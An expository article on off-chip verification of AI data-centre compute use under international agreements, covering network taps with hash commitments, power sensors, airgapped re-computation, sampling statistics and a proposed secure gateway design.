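# Off-chip verification of AI data centres: network taps, analog sensors and airgapped re-computation

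## What off-chip verification checks, and why the checks sit outside the chips

Off-chip verification is a proposed way of checking how an AI data centre has used its chips. The operator declares what the chips did, and an outside party checks the declaration using equipment separate from the chips: taps on the network cables, sensors that measure power and other physical quantities, and a small, separate cluster of computers that reruns samples of the declared work. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for agreements between states that distrust each other, although a government could apply much of it to domestic companies. Most designs date from 2025 and 2026, and nobody has yet tested one as a complete system.

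Suppose two rival states agree not to carry out AI training runs above a certain size. In training, computers process large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the later use of the finished model to answer requests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, calls this limit a compute threshold, which a treaty can express as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second).

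One of the two states has a site with 100,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation, such as data-centre GPUs) and must show that the site keeps the rule. Inspectors would learn very little about this by walking through the building. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pointed out that a harmful training run and a beneficial one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. The same racks can also serve customers one month and train a model the next. Inspectors could tell whether the site keeps the rule if the state handed over the code and data, but the state wants to protect these. A rival that obtained the weights would have the model, and the inference records contain whatever customers typed.

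The terms "Prover" and "Verifier" come from computer security. The Prover runs the data centre and must show that it keeps the rules. The Verifier checks the Prover's declarations, and may be the rival state itself or an international body. Each job that the Prover reports, with the model, data and code it says it used, is a declared workload. Nobody in this field assumes that the Prover is honest. Shavit treats it as a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rules if it gains by doing so and can still appear compliant. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, explains that the checks therefore need not make cheating impossible. They deter it once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating.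 Cankaya is just as suspicious of the Verifier, which in the worst case is a state and its companies trying to steal weights and code through the inspection equipment.

The equipment therefore has to produce evidence without revealing what the evidence contains. It deals with two kinds of traffic, edge traffic between the data centre and the outside world (north-south) and internal traffic between machines inside (east-west). A network tap copies the traffic on a data link. In most of the designs, the Verifier receives and keeps only a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the copied data, while the Prover keeps the data. Nobody can recover the data from the hash unless they are short or predictable enough to guess, and any change to the data produces a different hash. Months later, the Verifier can issue a challenge by choosing a hash and demanding the data behind it. The Prover cannot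 substitute an altered version, because its hash would not match. The data then go into an airgapped verification cluster, a small set of computers with no connection to outside networks, which both parties have secured and which releases only a brief agreed result.

### The four checks

What would the Verifier have to establish before it could believe that the site, and the state behind it, had kept the rule? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divide the question into four claims:

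- 1A: the Prover reports its declared work accurately. It really did train the model, or generate the outputs, in the way it says.
- 1B: the declared work meets the rules.
- 2A: the known data centres do nothing undeclared.
- 2B: no hidden data centres exist.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale computing broke the rules. "Large-scale" means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The scheme deliberately excludes anything much smaller, because policing it would mean intruding on ordinary computers. In practice the Verifier will have some doubt about each claim, and the largest doubt matters most, because a rational Prover would cheat where it is least likely to be caught. The whole regime therefore detects violations about as well as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues allow for one exception, in which a Prover might split a forbidden job between a hidden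 site and a known one, with each part too small to notice. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the threshold for the overall rule.

At the site with 100,000 accelerators, a Prover might train a forbidden model for three weeks and report the time as customer inference, which is a false report (1A). A Prover might also report everything truthfully and still be in breach, for instance by declaring training data that include prohibited biological sequences and hoping that the Verifier overlooks them (1B). An undeclared job (2A) leaves a gap in the totals. The site has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared workloads account for 64.8 million and the Prover gives no reason for idle machines, the missing 7.2 million are equivalent to 10,000 accelerators running for the whole month. Compute accounting compares the declared work with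 what the chips could have done, or with what measurements suggest they did.

Baker and colleagues argue for counting the work of chips, rather than electricity or software, because large numbers of accelerators are harder to hide and have fewer other uses. Electricity has too many other uses, they say, while algorithms and data take up so little physical space that a state could hide them almost anywhere.

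Taps, sensors and repeated computation mainly check whether the Prover's reports are accurate and whether a known site did any undeclared work. They help only indirectly in judging whether the declared work meets the rules. The Verifier can run tests on the records inside the airgapped cluster, but somebody must first choose the tests, and even a perfect record of a model's training does not show whether the agreed safety test was a good one. Still, most of the verification work is the same under any rule. Whether a treaty limits training compute, bans certain data or requires evaluations before release, the Verifier has to find out which models, data and code the Prover used.

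### The limit set by hidden data centres

These devices cannot detect a hidden site, because the Verifier cannot put a tap on a cable or a meter on a power line in a building it does not know about, and the records of the declared site would show no gap. Hidden sites therefore require other methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow and because better methods of distributed training will let many separate data centres act as one. Baker and colleagues similarly propose that inspectors check random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They list this as an off-chip method, although it has little in common with taps and sensors. For finding the buildings themselves, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification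 methods for international AI agreements*, discuss satellite images, heat signatures, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, and they describe a way to evade each. A state could build underground, discharge the heat into a large body of water, place the data centre inside a power plant or buy through shell companies. Inspections help once there is a suspect site.

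The importance of this limit depends on how much computing capacity can be hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that under an agreement the large clusters would be known and monitored, while violators might keep small secret ones. Violators would still want the large clusters for the heavy stages of training, and a review of that training could reveal methods they had developed in secret. That is a good reason to monitor known sites even when the search for hidden ones is imperfect. This reason is weaker if many small sites can together train a large model with little loss of efficiency, which Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume as a pessimistic case in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025). Old chips add to the problem. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators that governments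 might never locate, and that this untracked stock limits how small a training run any such system can reliably detect.

### Checks built into the chips

Some proposals would instead have the accelerators themselves supply the evidence, using two existing kinds of security feature. Secure boot aims to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on private data without revealing the data. Each party gets the result and a digital signature showing which program produced it. With these features, a chip could issue a signed certificate stating that a particular model came from particular code and data.

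Such a certificate would come from where the computation happens, which no external device can observe as directly. With a power meter or a tap, the Verifier must infer what the chip did and may get it wrong. Baker and colleagues accept that verification from outside is best suited to agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing. They add that keeping the error small might require a sensor or tap for every accelerator, and that taps able to record all communication between accelerators would require changes to proprietary hardware. They also say taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the Prover shares the keys.

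The checks sit outside the chips because the security features inside may fail. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel has reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related technologies. That count is hard to interpret, because companies that search harder also find more. But chip designers have reasons to search less hard than a treaty would require, since security often reduces performance and delays products. Software updates can fix some faults in firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, but the manufacturer usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million accelerators, about the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023 by one estimate, would cost $120 billion at $30,000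 each.

Between rivals, better engineering by the chipmaker would not be enough, because one side, or a company under its influence, may have designed or manufactured the chip. Cankaya describes an attack in which researchers altered only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical behaviour. Because they added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would hardly reveal the alteration. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors cannot verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, at least not without destroying it. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

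Devices outside the accelerators also contain electronics, and specialised security hardware has had flaws too, but the parties can do more to find and fix flaws in these devices. A tap has one narrow job and does not need the speed of a leading accelerator, so the two sides can agree on a simple published design, produce it together on older manufacturing lines, take random samples apart and replace the model if someone finds a flaw. Nobody has yet done this work, but Harack and colleagues estimate that a focused effort could design, build and deploy off-chip mechanisms in perhaps as little as several months, whereas chips with a new built-in mechanism would take several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's stock.

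A serious argument for putting the checks on the chips is that the necessary features need not be new. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, points out that processors, GPUs and network chips can already prove to third parties that they are genuine and run the latest security updates, and that confidential computing builds on this ability. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run private safety evaluations. Phone security has also improved. Breaking an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early and middle 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years. Baker and colleagues concede that existing chip features may prove secure enough and could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error of any approach.

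A pilot among cooperating organisations shows that the feature works, but provides no evidence about how it would fare against a state that has physical possession of the chips, years to study them and a strategic reason to defeat them. The existing features might well be adequate for a government overseeing its own companies, but it would be imprudent for the two rivals to rest the agreement on them alone. Harack and colleagues would use both the chips' security features and separate network hardware, because a flaw in the chips' features would not by itself corrupt commitments made by the network hardware.

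Some proposals fall between the two approaches. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (FlexHEG, 2025) describes secure devices that work alongside accelerators and could log what information each accelerator sent and to which others. Combined with other checks, these logs could support claims about a model's whole history. Baker and colleagues group this idea with network taps because a separate processor does the checking.

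### How the proposal developed

The first detailed proposal, by Shavit, relied on the chip to collect evidence. The accelerator's own firmware would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in its memory. The Prover would keep a transcript of each training run, including data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and the two parties would confirm that retraining from the transcript led to the saved weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain. Most later work keeps the retraining step and the concern with supply chains, but later authors have tried to collect the evidence without depending on the chip.

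In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart put more weight on the data centre's own records. The operator would keep a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier would re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trusted. The operator would then argue that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power consumption alone could reliably distinguish kinds of workload when a state was trying to deceive, and judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

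Two reports followed in July 2025. Baker and colleagues supplied the four checks and treated network taps and analog sensors as separate layers of verification, each of which should work if the other failed. Harack and colleagues proposed network hardware that would make commitments about all traffic, and a neutral data centre where the parties could examine the underlying data. They judged that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort, and they left open how costly and difficult the network approach would be at scale. By November, the idea had appeared in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which was written by researchers and is not under negotiation, lists measurements of power, heat and networking among its means of checking chip use. Where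 the available methods cannot give enough assurance, it requires the owner to switch the hardware off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) moved from the general scheme to specifying a gateway device that would hash all edge traffic without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. They aim to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the monitored cables, including by covert channels, which are unapproved routes that could carry information out unnoticed. The gateway does not directly prevent undeclared computation inside the building. They cover only checks 1A and 2A, leave hidden sites out of scope and state that the design still needs empirical validation.

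In the system Cankaya's overview describes, a customer's request enters the site over a tapped cable, an accelerator computes the answer, and the answer leaves by the same route. The tap hashes the traffic in both directions without sorting it into requests, and only the hashes go to the Verifier. The Prover stores the traffic and keeps a manifest, a list of which stretches of it belong to which job. Later the Verifier challenges a random sample. The Prover enters the matching data into the airgapped cluster, along with the model and settings it declared. The computers there check that the data match the hashes, then replay the job, which means running the declared computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. A mismatch may mean a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties need an agreed procedure for telling which. Baker and colleagues would add power meters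 and other analog sensors, from which the Verifier can estimate the accelerators' total work and compare it with the sum of the declared workloads. The power readings could expose a job that replay alone would miss because the Prover never declared it and its results stayed in the building, if it was large enough. The Verifier would still need the hashed records and the replay to establish which model the accelerators were running, because the meters could not show this.

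## Deciding how much undeclared computing must be caught

No combination of taps, meters and repeated computation will account for every operation at a large site, so the two parties have to decide how much unexplained work they can tolerate. A treaty is unlikely to state that amount directly. It might ban training runs above a certain size, or models with certain abilities, and somebody then has to convert the ban into a share of a site's capacity over some period. The result is a detection target, which is the smallest amount of hidden or misreported work that the Verifier must be likely to catch.

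### From a rule to a share of the site

Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. This is 40% of the peak rate that Shavit gives for NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, which is 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A Prover that diverts 1% of the accelerators, or 1,000, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) can perform 1,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 operations, which is about 3 × 10^24. Diverting 10% yields about 3 × 10^25.

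Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. It bases this low-precision estimate on the hardware and the length of the run. On these figures, 1% of the site's capacity would give the Prover about a seventh of a GPT-4 run, just under 7% would give it a full run, and 10% would give it about one and a half. If the treaty banned secret runs of that size, a target of 10% would be too loose. The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The Prover could reach that threshold by using 3.2% of the site's capacity for 90 days.

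The detection threshold has to be below the legal limit. In Shavit's scheme, a weight snapshot from before the run passed the limit does not prove a violation, because the Prover might have stopped training there. He therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit and suggests halving the threshold to compensate. A Verifier that wants to catch a run before it finishes needs an even lower threshold.

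The target also has to cover the whole state, because a government could order several companies to contribute to one run. Ten such sites that each hide 1% of their computing have 3 × 10^25 operations together. Shavit would treat all the Provers as a single large one, which requires many more inspections.

### Better algorithms shrink the margin

This section uses GPT-4 as a measure of computing, but the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If that rate continued, a target of 10% would have to fall to about 3% after one year and 1% after two to keep the same capability out of reach.

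By this estimate, the 1% target is already too loose for some purposes. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three and a half years the computing needed to match GPT-4 would fall to about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, or 0.14% of the illustrative site's capacity over 90 days. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would still take just 0.6% of that capacity.

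Nobody knows well how fast algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed to reach a given AI capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

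It is also doubtful that any single rate applies to a small secret run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as computing grows: the move to an early form of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over an older design rose from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a small run would gain less than the general trend suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below any run that a treaty would need to cover, so applying their results to such runs requires extrapolation.

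Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, might help a cheating Prover more than scale hurts it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the original training compute. A Prover that lawfully owns a large model could use it as the teacher.

A rule that aims to hold capability constant therefore has to tighten continually. But Epoch AI points out that under a fixed threshold, regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or loosen the rule by raising the threshold over time. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep any particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to watch the most advanced work, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. If those preparations took too long, states could slow the trend by limiting chip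 manufacture and perhaps the larger experiments on algorithms, at considerable cost.

### Deterring a cheat who must stay unnoticed

The Verifier also has to decide how likely detection must be, and it need not insist on certainty. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, worked out the reasoning for a problem in cryptography, in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from their private data. Cryptographers usually assumed either a semi-honest opponent, who follows the instructions but tries to learn too much, or a malicious one, who will do anything. Methods that guard only against a semi-honest opponent give weak protection, and those that guard against a malicious one were too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell added a covert adversary between the two, who will cheat but wants to stay unnoticed. They thought this described many companies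 and governments, and Shavit later assumed the Prover was an adversary of this kind.

Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, greater than 0 and at most 1. If a party tries to cheat, the others detect the attempt with probability at least ε. In their protocol's spot check, one party sends two scrambled versions of a program, and the other opens one at random to see whether the sender constructed it correctly. This gives ε = 1/2. If the sender provides ten versions and the receiver opens nine, ε rises to 9/10.

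The factor must be the chance of catching the party when it cheats. Aumann and Lindell imagine a party that behaves honestly 99% of the time, which no check could catch more than 1% of the time overall. For a data centre, the factor is the chance of detection if the Prover commits a violation of the target size.

A check deters cheating if q × L > G, where q is the chance of exposure, L is the loss from exposure and G is the gain from cheating. If q is 95%, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain, but if q is 10%, it has to be more than ten times as large. A weak check can still deter cheating if exposure would end the agreement and lead the rival to resume training.

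L and G depend on politics, and better equipment changes neither very much. A state that expected lasting military superiority from a forbidden model might accept any penalty its rival could impose, particularly if it already had the model when it was caught. Aumann and Lindell allow for this, since they do not assume that a party will always put avoiding exposure first.

The loss from being caught also depends on whether the accuser can convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later cryptography paper, notes that in the basic covert model the honest party cannot persuade a judge that the other party cheated. It adds a certificate that the honest party can publish without revealing its own data, and that a dishonest party cannot forge to frame an innocent one. It argues that a small deterrence factor is then enough. Off-chip verification has a similar problem, because the evidence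 is inside a sealed cluster and a mismatch may be only a technical fault.

### How many records to check

Repeating all of a site's work would take as much computing as the site itself, so the Verifier checks a random sample of the records. Let p be the fraction of records that are false. A randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − p. If the Verifier makes k independent choices, the chance that every one of them is true is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of finding at least one false record is

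1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of the records are false, the Verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record in 300 checks. If 0.1% are false, 300 checks give only a 26% chance, and the Verifier needs 3,200 to reach 96%, as in Cankaya and colleagues' example. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false. If 1% or more of the records were false, there would be at most a 5% chance that 300 checks found none, so finding none does not prove that fewer than 1% are false.

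The formula does not depend on the size of the site. If one record in a hundred is false, each draw has a 1% chance of picking a false one, whether the site produced a million records or a billion. This is the main reason to think a small airgapped cluster could check a very large data centre.

However, the same percentage of undeclared computing amounts to more work at a larger site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then the largest, could do 23 such runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. One percent of that is 0.7 of a GPT-4 run, compared with 0.15 at the illustrative site. Lee expected another Microsoft site to manage over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, and 1% of its capacity would be enough for more than two secret GPT-4 runs every month.

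As sites grow, the Verifier must lower p to catch a run of fixed size, and k rises in proportion to site size. Shavit shows the same effect for inspections of chips rather than records. He assumes that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Google's PaLM (2.6 × 10^24 operations) within 30 days of its end, and that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. They would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year if the Prover owned 100,000, and about 300,000 if it owned 10 million.

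*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers this growth affordable. It calculates that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year if the world had 2.5 billion relevant chips and a violation needed 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. It estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines about 140,000 items a year. Doubling the 2.5 billion chips would double the number of inspections, but the world economy would also have to be about twice as large to produce that many chips.

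### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a false record always fails when the Verifier checks it. If the check detects only half of false records, the effective p is halved, and the chance that 300 checks catch at least one at a 1% false rate falls from 95% to 78%. Random checks are much less likely to find some forgeries. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing" attacks, in which the Prover presents segments of different training runs as one continuous run. Each segment replays correctly, and only the joins are wrong. With three joins among 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would find one about 9% of the time. They recommend running a low-compute test on every segment.

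The Verifier must also choose the sample at random, after the Prover has committed to the records. A Prover that knew the choice in advance could keep those records accurate and falsify the rest. The taps therefore send hashes immediately, and the Verifier issues its challenges later. The Prover might still claim to have lost an incriminating record, so the agreement must count a missing record as a failure.

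Each record's chance of selection should be proportional to the computing it covers. Suppose the Prover files a three-month training job as one record among a million customer requests. Even if the job used a tenth of the site's computing, 300 random draws from the list would have only a 0.03% chance of including it. The Verifier can avoid this by randomly drawing accelerator-hours, of which the illustrative site has 216 million in 90 days, and checking the record that covers each one. A false job that took 1% of the hours then has a 1% chance of selection at each draw, however the Prover divides it into records. This works only if the declared hours are right, and a Prover could exaggerate the hours of an honest job to hide those used by a secret one.

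The period matters for a similar reason. A job that takes 1% of the site for 90 days is only 0.25% of the year's work. If the Verifier spreads 300 checks over the year, it has about a 52% chance of catching the job. It needs 300 checks each quarter to get back to 95%.

Checking the Prover's records cannot reveal work that was left out of them, however many checks the Verifier makes. In the formula, p is the share of the supplied records that are false. If the Prover reports the work of 90,000 accelerators honestly and omits the work of the other 10,000, p is zero and every check passes. Shavit's inspectors avoid this problem by sampling physical chips instead of records, but they then depend on logs made inside the chip. With off-chip methods, the Verifier has to rely on compute accounting, which uses sensors that have their own errors.

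False records and missing records therefore have to share one allowance. At the illustrative site, a limit of 10^25 operations in 90 days is 3.2% of capacity. If the parties split this equally between the two, following the buffer that Baker and colleagues suggest, the Verifier has to catch false records covering 1.6% of the work, which 186 properly weighted checks would do with 95% probability. It also has to notice when 1.6% of the work is missing from the records, which it cannot do reliably if its estimate of the total is uncertain by 5%. Thousands more checks on the records would not help, because the Prover can leave the forbidden job out of them.

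## Recording all traffic at the edge of the data centre

A Prover can leave a forbidden job out of its records, but it will usually want to get the results out of the building, and they have to leave over a cable. If the Verifier has a fingerprint of all the traffic that crossed the site's boundary, the Prover must later be able to explain all of it, including the traffic that carried the results.

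Harack and colleagues call such a boundary a digital perimeter, a barrier that no data can cross without the Verifier noticing. They describe four versions. An air gap leaves the site with no outside connection, and couriers deliver encrypted files and their keys separately. Network verification uses special hardware to make hash commitments to all traffic in both directions. A cryptographic boundary has a gateway that uses one key from each party to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither can read it alone. The fourth version combines network verification with a cryptographic boundary. Network verification is the only practical choice for a site that answers customers' requests all day, because an airgapped site cannot serve them and customers could not read answers encrypted with two governments' keys.

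Harack and colleagues left open which hardware would make the commitments. They doubted that both states would trust existing high-speed network equipment, and simpler equipment that both could trust might slow the site down. As a fallback, they asked whether two independently designed systems, neither trusted by both sides, could compute the same commitments while only the Prover's system kept the data. Cankaya and colleagues designed a system along these lines, the Secure Gateway Device, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

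### The path of one packet

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model at the site. The question travels as one or more packets. Each packet has a header containing addresses and sequence numbers, and a payload containing the content. The packets arrive encrypted at the site's outer router. A gateway just inside the router decrypts them, and they then pass through the Secure Gateway Device to the server that runs the model. The answer takes the same route in reverse, so it passes through the device before the gateway encrypts it.

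The answer needs closer control because it leaves the data centre. The device first normalises the headers. Network standards let the sender choose the values of some header fields, and a Prover could use those values to send a message. Some of these fields, such as the padding that brings a short packet up to the minimum length, have no function, so the device sets them to zero. Others must be unpredictable, so the device overwrites them with random values. For example, an attacker who could guess the number at which a connection starts counting its data could insert false data into the connection.

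Each end of the connection still uses the numbers it generated, so the device keeps a table of the originals and translates between old and new values in every later packet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the table needs about 200 bytes per connection. Network engineers call a device that rewrites traffic this way an active warden.

The device then holds the packets briefly (10 milliseconds in the paper's example) and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them no longer carry information. To do this, it must convert the incoming light into bits and retransmit them with its own laser, which also removes any signal hidden in the colour or polarisation of the original light.

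A hash processor inside the device computes one hash over a group of payloads and sends it to the Verifier on a separate fibre. The hash excludes the headers, which the device has already rewritten. Cankaya says in the later system overview that the tap should not send timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information. Each party instead uses its own clock to record when the hash arrives.

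If the site also encrypts its internal links, the device hashes the encrypted payloads, and the Prover must store the keys so that the airgapped cluster can read the data later. A Prover that chose its own keys could hide information in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that both parties generate the keys together.

### How each side watches the other's device

The hash processor belongs to the Verifier and reads every customer's answer in plaintext. No Prover would accept this if it had to trust the Verifier's account of what the processor sends back. If the Prover supplied the processor instead, the Verifier could not be sure the hashes were genuine. The two sides could try to build a chip that both trust, but such efforts have a poor record in nuclear arms control.

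The design avoids the problem with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that one common type is two strands of glass fused together, and another is a pattern etched into a glass chip. Neither has transistors or software. A second simple component, the optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction, so a party that receives a copy cannot send anything back along the same fibre.

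A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier's processor sends. The Prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy. They would differ if the processor had added customer data to its output or altered a hash to encode a message.

The Verifier's processor might still send a message through the timing of the hashes or the properties of the light, so the hashes pass through a re-timer that the Prover controls. But the Prover could use the re-timer to replace hashes. Another splitter therefore returns a copy of the re-timer's output to the Verifier's processor, which checks that the hashes have not changed. Both parties monitor the active warden in the same way to check that it rewrote each header correctly.

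The warden's random values are harder to check, since one random number looks much like another. If the Prover supplied them, it could choose values that carried a message out of the building. If the Verifier supplied them, it could predict them and attack the Prover's connections. Cankaya and colleagues use a joint coin flip:

1. Each party's device picks a number and sends the other a hash commitment to it.
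2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.

If the Prover picks 1011 and the Verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. Each party had to commit before it saw the other's number, so neither could steer the result, and it is random as long as one of them chose at random. A real system would use much longer numbers, because anyone could find a four-bit number from its hash by trying all sixteen. The devices prepare long lists of values in advance, which avoids a delay for each packet. The warden uses the values in order, so both sides can check that it used the right one. The Verifier's device also learns the values, so every channel it could use to send them out must be monitored.

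In this arrangement, each side needs processors that it trusts, but no processor needs the trust of both sides. Both must also trust the glass and the cabling, which are much easier to inspect than a chip. Cankaya proposes that inspectors examine splitters under a microscope and be able to remove any of them for laboratory tests at short notice. A Verifier's device can still leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong hash, so Cankaya would have the parties agree on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

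### Answering a challenge

Months later, the Verifier picks a hash from its store and asks the Prover to account for it. The Prover has to know which pieces of which answers went into that hash. Cankaya and colleagues illustrate this with a hashing window of 150 frames, the units in which an Ethernet cable carries packets. Each frame contains one token, a word or part of a word. One customer's prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next customer's produces 70.

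The first hash, h1, covers all 120 tokens of the first answer and tokens 1 to 30 of the second. The second hash, h2, covers tokens 31 to 70 of the second answer and the next 110 frames the site sends. The Prover keeps an index of these positions. If the Verifier challenges h1, the Prover sends both prompts, both answers and the positions to the checking facility. The facility runs the prompts through the declared model, rebuilds the 150 frames, hashes them and compares the result with h1.

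The size of the window affects both how many hashes the Verifier must store and how much work it takes to check one. If each hash covered a single frame, the Verifier could ask about a single token but would have to store an enormous number of hashes. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the hashes would take up very little storage, but checking one would mean repeating a month of work.

In the later overview, the taps do not detect where an answer begins or ends, because equipment that could would be more complicated and therefore easier to attack. A manifest supplies this information instead, and the Verifier does not have to trust it because the checking facility can compare its labels with the data. Data that do not match the hash fail the challenge outright, while a replay that gives a different answer leads to an investigation.

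Matching data prove only that the Prover has handed over the same bytes that crossed the boundary. Repeating the computation also shows that the declared model would have produced those bytes from those prompts. Cankaya and colleagues argue that after enough successful checks, the Prover could not have run hidden jobs, because it would have had no spare time or chips. But the hashes do not show how many chips were busy, so this conclusion also depends on compute accounting.

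The Prover also has to explain traffic unrelated to customers, such as engineers logging in to repair machines and the steady flow of status messages from management software. If the parties exempted this traffic, a Prover could hide results in it. Cankaya asks other specialists how far an operator could realistically be required to show that everything leaving the site follows from what came in, and treats the question as open.

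### How much data the parties must keep

For their storage estimate, Cankaya and colleagues chose a deliberately wasteful case. They assume 100,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. This is close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own service, about 14,800 tokens a second from a server with eight GPUs. The site then produces

100,000 × 2,000 = 2 × 10^8 tokens a second.

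Services that display an answer as the model writes it often send each token separately, in a wrapper of about 200 bytes that repeats details such as the model's name. At 200 bytes per token, the site sends 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second. Cankaya considers a capacity of 400 gigabits a second sufficient for the whole site.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the site sends 6.3 × 10^15 tokens a year. If every token has its own frame and every frame its own 32-byte hash, the Verifier must store 200 petabytes (PB) of hashes. The Prover must store 200 bytes for each token, or 1,260 PB. This requires 45,000 28-terabyte disks, which cost about €22.5 million at €500 each.

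That sum covers disks for only one copy of the plaintext. Storing the Verifier's hashes would take about 7,000 more disks, costing roughly €3.6 million, and the estimate excludes backups, electricity and the servers that hold the disks. The storage cost is still small compared with the cost of the site, where the chips alone would cost $3 billion at $30,000 per accelerator.

Hashing frames in groups of 150 cuts the Verifier's storage from 200 PB to 1.3 PB, which fits on about 50 disks. It does not reduce the Prover's storage, because the Prover still has to keep the data behind each hash. The Prover could save space by putting more tokens in each wrapper, compressing the records, or storing only the tokens and rebuilding the wrappers when the Verifier issues a challenge. Three bytes are enough to identify a token in a vocabulary of 200,000, so a year of bare tokens would take about 19 PB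 instead of 1,260 PB. The rebuilt traffic would have to match the original exactly, or the hashes would differ.

The paper's upper bound applies only to the case it considers, a site that serves text to outside customers on Hopper chips. Faster chips would raise the totals in proportion. The paper ignores incoming prompts because the wrappers make the outgoing traffic about ten times larger than the incoming traffic, even if prompts contain twenty times as many tokens as answers. A site that produced video or regularly copied large files to other sites would need its own estimate.

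### When the Verifier could guess the content

Hashing frames in groups also protects customers' privacy, because the Verifier could work out a short message by hashing likely ones and looking for a match. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the Verifier could read every answer the site sent using a table of only 200,000 entries.

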